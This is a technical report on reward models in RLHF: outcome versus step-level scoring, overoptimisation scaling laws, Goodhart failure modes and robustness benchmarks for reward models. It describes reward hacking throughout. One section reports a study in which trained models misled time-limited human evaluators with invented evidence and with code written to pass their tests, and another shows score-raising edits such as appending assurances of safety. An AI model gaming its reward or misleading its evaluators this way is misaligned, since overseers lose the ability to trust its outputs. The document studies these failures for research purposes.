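# Vulnerabilities of outcome reward models in RLHF, and what step-level scoring adds

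## How a reward model scores an answer, once or step by step

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical estimate of how good the answer is. Developers of large language models need these estimates because they cannot pay people to read every answer a model produces in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of reward models, people compare a limited number of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

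An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a finished answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, so a ten-step derivation gets ten scores. Both kinds of score are proxies for real quality, and a policy can raise them without answering any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Some researchers have promoted step scores as safer, while others now argue that they give a policy more to exploit.

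### Fitting a score to comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired labellers which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written, then had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

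The reward model itself is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

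where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $D$ the set of comparisons and $r_\theta$ the score. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. With the scores the other way round the loss would be 1.31. A gap of 3 in the right direction brings it down to 0.05. So training pushes the two scores apart, in the order the labeller gave, and with less force as the gap widens.

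Adding ten to both scores does not change the loss, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shift the whole scale so that the human-written answers average zero. More seriously, the loss constrains scores only through pairs that somebody compared. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose comparisons they were trained on, and those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That accuracy is about as good as one could ask for on ordinary answers, but it does not measure how well the models score kinds of answers the labellers never saw.

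The last stage trains the policy, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to maximise the score minus a penalty. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy in training, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If the policy now gives an answer twenty times the probability that the starting model gave it, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.3 of its reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL distance between the two models, hence "KL penalty".

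Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. The second helps prevent reward hacking, but only indirectly, because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, whether its answers have improved or only score higher.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, they sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score.

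### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

RLHF scores answers with a preference reward model, which is trained on comparisons to predict which answer a labeller would choose. It is an outcome reward model (ORM) because it gives one score to a complete answer. In papers on mathematical reasoning, however, "ORM" usually means a model trained on correctness labels.

That second kind goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. With $y=1$ for a correct solution, $y=0$ for an incorrect one, and $r$ the predicted probability of correctness, the usual loss is

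$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

The third source uses a program instead of a learned scorer. The program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the tests if the task is to write code, and returns 1 or 0. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this the success reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. If a confident, well-laid-out solution ends in the wrong number, its success reward is 0. A correctness-trained ORM should also score it low but can be wrong, and a preference reward model may score it highly because labellers tend to like confidence and good layout.

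For final answers, the exact check may well be a better training signal than an ORM. Gao and colleagues added an ORM's score to the success reward and got no improvement, presumably because the check already supplied everything the ORM estimates. For reasoning, though, an ORM can be the better signal. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people search for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. Starting from a model that had seen only five worked examples, training on final-answer checks left mistakes in 12.4% of such solutions, compared with 5.5% when an ORM chose the training samples. Their ORM's predictions also agreed better with human labels of the individual steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues say this may be specific to their dataset of grade-school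 problems.

### Scoring each step

A PRM makes the same kind of prediction after every step. For a solution with $K$ steps, with $y_i$ the label of step $i$ and $r_i$ its score, the loss is a sum of $K$ terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

The problem below comes from the labelling interface in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. The slip in step 5 and all the scores are made up for illustration.

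| Step | Text | Correct so far? | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x. | yes | 0.99 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | yes | 0.98 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | yes | 0.97 |
| 4 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | yes | 0.96 |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | no | 0.12 |
| 6 | So x = 7. | no | 0.10 |

An ORM would return one score for the whole solution, say 0.35, which suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show where. The PRM's scores drop at the line where the 7 should have become 14. Ranking whole solutions still requires combining the six step scores into one, and the method matters because the minimum here is 0.10 and the mean is 0.69.

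The meaning of a step score depends on where the labels came from. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral up to the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided that cost by having a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labelling the step good if at least one completion reached the right answer. Step 5 above could therefore be labelled good if a single completion happened to arrive at 14. On 160 steps also labelled by hand, the automatic labels matched the human ones 86% of the time with four completions per step, and less often with more. So a score of 0.9 may mean "no mistake so far" from one PRM and "the right answer is still within reach" from another. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining a process reward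 among the drawbacks of the approach.

*Math-Shepherd* also shows that the type of label and the type of scorer are separate choices, since it is a PRM whose labels all derive from final answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) draws this distinction explicitly. An ORM can also check individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model checks the steps of a solution in its own written reasoning and then gives a single verdict, and its training rewards only the verdict. This report distinguishes an ORM from a PRM by how many scores reach the optimiser, regardless of how the scorer produces them.

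With a success reward alone, the policy gets one signal at the end of each solution, which is called a sparse reward. A PRM supplies a dense one, at every step. Gao and colleagues write the combined objective in roughly this form:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Correct}(q,s) + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(q,p^{(k)}\big) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid q)}\Big]$$

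Here $q$ is the question, $s$ the solution, $p^{(k)}$ the solution up to step $k$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves only the sparse objective.

Dense rewards make credit assignment easier. When a long solution fails, step scores can show which line was wrong, while a single low score cannot. Selection experiments support this. Lightman and colleagues used best-of-n selection on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Their PRM beat their ORM at every n, by more as n grew, and reached 78.2%. The two models had learned from different data, but the PRM also won in a smaller experiment that removed the difference. They kept the policy fixed throughout, so these results don't show what happens when a policy trains on the scores. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy this way, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rose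 from 77.9% to 84.1% with step scores and to 81.8% with an ORM. Dense rewards therefore do not have to lead to reward hacking, at least in a run of that length with a KL penalty.

### Three levels of pressure

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a weak guide to how it scores altered or optimised ones. Stress tests use such inputs to find where the score no longer reflects quality. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) groups these tests into three tiers and applies them to PRMs, but they suit ORMs equally well.

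The mildest test makes a fixed edit to existing answers and compares the scores before and after. Rewording a correct solution should leave its score unchanged, while adding a false assumption should lower it a good deal. The tester needs only the reward model's scores, and a person can read every test case, but the method finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for.

Automatic search removes that restriction by looking for any text that raises the score of a bad answer. Tiwari and colleagues follow the reward model's gradients, which requires access to its internal weights. The strings they find need not resemble anything a language model would write, and they treat the result as a worst case. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use one milder method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They train a second language model to write answers that one reward model scores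 highly and another scores low, which requires only scores and no gradients.

The third level is to train a policy on the score, as a developer would, and check whether its answers actually improve as the score rises. This requires a better measure of quality, called the gold reward, which can be human judgement, a stronger reward model or, in mathematics, the known answers. This level is the most expensive of the three and the closest to actual use. Nobody designs an exploit in advance, so the test reveals one only if it exists and training happens to find it.

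### Exploits without an attacker

Most reward model failures in RLHF involve no deliberate attacker, despite terms like "attack" and "adversarial", though sometimes a person does write text to get a high mark from an automatic grader. Cobbe and colleagues sampled solutions and kept the one their verifier scored highest. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing chance of finding a solution that fools the verifier. This happened even though the policy had never trained against the verifier. A large enough pool will contain some wrong solutions with high scores, and choosing the highest-scoring solution selects for them.

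Training does this more thoroughly, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains in statistical terms that the reward model needs to stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation moves towards, and that a good fit to past comparisons does not guarantee this. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made a similar point about an agent that finds a bug in its reward function. To the agent, the bug is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward".

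*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. A proxy can fail because of the ordinary gap between it and the goal (regressional), because its relationship to the goal changes at extremes (extremal), because its link to the goal was never causal (causal), or because somebody games it (adversarial). Best-of-n is subject to regressional failure from the start, since the top score out of hundreds is partly luck. Hard training adds extremal failure.

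In a stress test, an attacker can submit any string, even one that no policy would produce in a million samples. A policy in training can only reinforce what it samples, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. A bizarre string that earns a high score therefore proves that the reward model has a flaw, but it is only weak evidence that a policy would find that flaw during training.

### The attack-surface claim

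Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) state the case against step scores in the introduction to *EST-PRM*, a study that stress-tests PRMs. They write that "sparse outcome-based reward models show systematic vulnerabilities under stress testing", but that "dense step-level supervision expands the attack surface". Their reason is that every intermediate scoring decision is one more thing that can fail. The attack surface here is the set of scoring decisions and combining rules that an optimiser or an attacker could exploit.

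They cite three works for the first sentence, none of which is a stress test. Amodei and colleagues describe the first as a list of five practical research problems. It proposes training a reward function against an adversary but, as Bukharin and colleagues point out, does not implement the idea. The second is Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2018), describes as an attempt to categorise the ways proxies fail. The third is a 2023 survey of open problems in RLHF by Casper and colleagues. The sentence may well be true, but it needs support from other sources.

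The second sentence is supported by an argument but no citation. Shihab and colleagues test five PRMs and, as a baseline, a language model prompted to act as a critic. They test no outcome reward model, so their experiments can show that PRMs have weaknesses but not that PRMs have more weaknesses than outcome reward models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes a related position, that a PRM brings back at the step level the "gameability and opacity" that success rewards had removed from outcomes. That position compares a learned scorer with an exact check, which is a different question from whether to score an answer once or step by step.

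Whether scoring more steps makes a reward model easier or harder to exploit depends on how the step scores are combined. Each extra step adds a chance to collect undeserved reward if the scores are summed, but if the solution's reward is its lowest step score, each one adds a test that a bad solution has to pass.

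## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against one score

Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall once they selected from too many samples. A policy that trains for too long on a reward model's score tends to follow the same course: its answers improve at first and then get worse while the score keeps climbing. Researchers call the second phase overoptimisation. The standard measurements of it come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao of the 2024 work on success rewards.)

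### A reward model in place of the human judge

Tracking how quality changes during optimisation takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model in place of human labellers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, and then optimised a policy against each proxy using either best-of-n selection or PPO. The gold model could then score as many of the resulting answers as they needed.

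One riddle from their appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the effect on a single prompt. With ten samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With a hundred samples, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and with 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, which most people would not. It is a learned scorer with its own quirks, and the clean trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

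### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the starting one. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and measure gold reward in standard deviations. Two short formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ determines the early gain, and $b$ determines how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. For best-of-n, the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The table uses made-up coefficients, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for both methods.

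| $d$ | KL distance | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 2 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.50 (peak) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | about 4,400 | −0.98 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | about 10²⁴ | −19.9 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at about six samples here, and by 150 samples the extra selection has cancelled the whole gain. The RL curve peaks later and falls more slowly, returning to zero only at $d = 7.39$.

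The table does not show that RL is better than best-of-n. It uses the same coefficients for both methods, which puts RL ahead from the first row. The real coefficients differ, and Gao and colleagues found that RL needs more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. (They also note that the RL formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.) KL distance is a poor way to compare methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, with RL starting behind and ending at a somewhat higher peak.

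Within one method, the formulas are useful for prediction. Best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a reward of $a^2/4b$, and RL peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ with a reward of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. Halving $b$ to 0.25 in the example would double the peak reward for best-of-n, to 1, and nearly quadruple it for RL, to about 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000. It still held, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

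### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. As the proxy grew, $b$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the RL runs $a$ hardly changed, so a bigger reward model let the policy improve for longer but did not make it improve faster at the start.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. New data helped more than repeated passes over the same data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

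At any given KL distance, adding the standard KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, so it amounted to early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A developer can also collect fresh comparisons partway through and retrain the reward model on them. If the coefficients stay the same in each round, splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. Each doubling of $k$ then adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

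### A retest with newer models

All of these results come from GPT-3 models and a gold model from 2022. The closest recent test is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It examined how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 work had left vague.

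They begin with a simplified mathematical model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL distance the policy may travel, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

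The first term in the minimum accounts for the early part of the older curves, since $\sqrt{K}$ equals $d$. The second term is a limit set by the data. Past a KL distance of about $\log(pM)$, the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good, and further optimisation can only follow the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and measured the peak gold reward under best-of-n. It grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were noiseless and about 0.95 to 0.96 when a third of them were flipped. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Its exact form is less certain than its slowness, because $\log M$ fits nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

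However, they used best-of-n and reweighted a fixed pool of samples to approximate ideal RL, without training any policies, so their work does not directly test the 2022 formula for RL. The effect of policy size is also unsettled. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one gained less but reached its peak at almost the same KL distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites that result alongside two others that point in opposite directions. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion one, under methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the other, more capable agents exploited misspecified rewards more.

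### Why quality turns down

The formulas describe the fall but don't explain it. For an explanation, Gao and colleagues turn to the four variants of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

The regressional variant is plain selection of noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $m$ is then

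$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid \text{proxy}=m] = m\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. A reward model trained on labels from tired or hurried annotators would behave like this, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better answer, but the improvement is smaller than the difference in scores. Regressional error can therefore explain disappointing gains but not a fall in quality.

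In extremal failure, the proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues think $b$ mainly measures this failure, and that larger proxies have a smaller $b$ because they generalise better to unusual answers.

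Length can fail causally as well. Informative answers tend to be long, but the information is what makes them good. A policy that adds words without adding information raises the score and leaves the quality where it was, even at quite ordinary lengths. (Biases towards length and tone are common enough in reward models to need a treatment of their own.)

The adversarial variant needs an agent with aims of its own, such as a policy that works out how its grader judges and writes to mislead it. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. But Manheim and Garrabrant also count as adversarial the case where someone ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's own search then worsens the extremal or regressional problem, which fairly describes RLHF.

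### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

One might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but harmless, so that raising it never lowers the real reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Formally, two reward functions with expected values $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

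$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

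That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. The proxy scores a robot that cleans the attic half the time above one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 against 0), while the true reward scores it below (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Language models are stochastic policies, so any useful but imperfect reward model is hackable.

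How much this matters is open to dispute. The theorem guarantees that a bad trade exists somewhere among all possible policies, but not that training would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative and show that any finite set of policies allows non-trivial unhackable pairs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the standard too strict to be useful. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By that definition, a reasonable reward model can still be hackable, and the practical question is how far the policy can move before the correlation breaks down.

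### When a KL penalty cannot help

The KL penalty is meant to limit that movement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that its success depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed, particularly on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Stock market returns are the usual example, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

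KL distance increases very little when a policy makes an extremely rare answer merely rare. Suppose that the starting policy gives some answer one time in a million, and that the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand, and is otherwise unchanged, raises its average reward by about 1 at a KL distance of only 0.006. If rewards followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same KL distance would allow a gain of at most 0.11. With heavy tails there is always an even rarer answer with an even larger score, which allows a larger gain for the same KL distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such tails, there are policies with average reward as high as one likes and KL distance as close to zero as one likes that are no more useful than the starting model.

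If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, weakening the penalty instead lets real quality rise without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a different argument to prove a related result, that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether overoptimising is useless or harmful.

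Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and searched automatically for strings with very high rewards. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. Using the best string from the search one time in a hundred would have added more than 13 units of KL distance but raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, so this is evidence against heavy tails in these two models but doesn't rule them out in general.

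The finding seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, who saw gold reward fall with reward models of the same general kind. Gold reward should not fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption is probably wrong, since whatever earns an undeserved score may also make the answer worse. They show that dependence can cause problems even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In their example, the reward model is exact on very good and very bad answers, but noisy on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and stricter selection stops improving the answers.

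Two obvious responses are to change the penalty or to change the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows with the square of the change in probability. The freak answer that added 0.006 to the KL divergence adds about 1 to the $\chi^2$ divergence. They apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its choice of actions, and report that it prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty in four settings, one of them RLHF. Changing the reward to a bounded one, such as a success reward of 0 or 1, rules out the catastrophic case. A single step score from a process reward model is also bounded, but a sum of step scores is not if the policy can add unlimited steps. Ensembles of reward models and adversarial training are meant to reduce the errors in the reward.

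### Accurate reward models that teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the most accurate reward model available is not always the best choice for RL. It is the best choice for best-of-n, because selection there depends only on the ranking, and a model that ranks perfectly always picks the best sample.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO update a policy using differences in reward between its answers. If a reward model gives those answers nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the model ranks them correctly. Reward variance is the variance of the score over the policy's answers to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this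 minimum time tenfold.

The paper's main experiment used a strong reward model as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several others. One had perfect accuracy by construction because it compressed the ground truth's scores without changing their order, which reduced the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on proxies that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's answers correctly but spread their scores further apart. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With proxies of this kind, however, the true reward levels off earlier and may decline. Higher variance therefore helps the policy improve faster, while accuracy determines how long it can train before reward hacking sets in.

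The same experiment shows why published accuracy figures can mislead. The proxy trained entirely on other models' answers ranked 76% of such answers correctly but only 59% of the policy's own. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's answers ranked 63% of other models' answers correctly and 66% of the policy's own. The first proxy would have scored well above the second on a standard benchmark, yet Razin and colleagues found that models of its type worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

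Low variance is also the weak point of the success reward. If the policy never solves a problem, every answer earns 0, so the variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Step scores can still differ between failed attempts.

### When the fooled judge is a person

Gao and colleagues treat the gold model as correct by definition. They acknowledge the main gap in their work, which is that labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, making the gold reward itself wrong. The survey by Casper and colleagues is a common reference for the wider difficulty of getting accurate human feedback.

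In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges. They separate three things that RLHF tends to conflate: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what reward it earns in training. Training optimises the reward, and they ask whether the policy learns to be correct or only to win approval.

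The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. It was trained with PPO against one of two reward models: a general one, fitted to preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, or a task-specific one, fitted to human judgements of such arguments. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and its reward came from the two simplest available unit tests instead of a learned reward model. This check was deliberately weak, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly write a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw work from before and after training without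 knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

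Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness cannot affect it. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained, but still made more mistakes.

The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently, and the evidence it invented was easier to believe. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. This pushed evaluators to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it typically failed the evaluator's first test.

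When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when their answers were wrong, so the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from RL itself. It is harder to say how far the numbers carry over to other settings. The models were small, there were only two tasks, and the time limits were tight, so people with an hour per program might well have caught more errors. But short time limits are realistic for much of the feedback that developers collect, which comes from people who spend about a minute on an answer.

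The usual safeguard, having a developer read some of the outputs for problems, also misses this kind of failure. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic alternative, a probe of the model's internal activations. The probe had detected wrong programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs from ordinary RLHF.

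## Edits that change the score but not the quality

The mildest stress test is a fixed edit to an existing answer. It needs no optimiser, so a developer can use it before committing to a training run.

### Invariance and sensitivity

In one example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and it scored 4.47. The third repeats the mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66.

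So the error cost 0.01 and the extra clause earned 0.19. A good reward model would do roughly the opposite, which means meeting two requirements. Invariance means that an edit that keeps quality the same should not change the ranking of answers. Sensitivity means that an edit that harms an answer should lower its score. Testing only one of them is risky, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly invariant and completely useless. (Tiwari and colleagues hold process reward models to the same two requirements, and Shihab and colleagues measure how far their scores rise under label-preserving edits. Those results need separate treatment.)

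Invariance tests mostly compare rankings and not raw scores, because few edits leave quality exactly as it was. Quotation marks around an answer make it slightly worse, but if both answers in a pair get them, the better one is still better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) puts this formally. Let $y^w$ be the better answer to a prompt $x$ and $y^l$ the worse one, and let a tilde mark the edited versions. If people would still choose $\tilde y^w$ over $\tilde y^l$, the reward model fails when

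$$R(x,y^w) > R(x,y^l) \quad\text{yet}\quad R(\tilde x,\tilde y^w) < R(\tilde x,\tilde y^l)$$

One of its examples is a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one until the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe. A policy could easily learn to end every response with such an assurance.

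### Twenty-eight edits that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested invariance on a larger scale. It started from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that pairs a good and a bad answer to each prompt and counts how often a reward model scores the good one higher. Leading models get 95% or more of the pairs right. *reWordBench* altered the pairs in 28 ways and retested ten of the top models from the end of 2024. Seven were classifiers, which output a score, and three were generative models, which are language models that read both answers and pick the better one.

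The first group of edits uses templates that keep the original wording, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side or repeating "and true is true" at the end. The second imitates noise that might occur in real use, such as paraphrases, typos, missing words, and translation into Spanish and back. The third targets code, maths and safety prompts. All 28 edits follow fixed rules that don't use the model under test. Wu and colleagues expect that learned attacks would do more damage.

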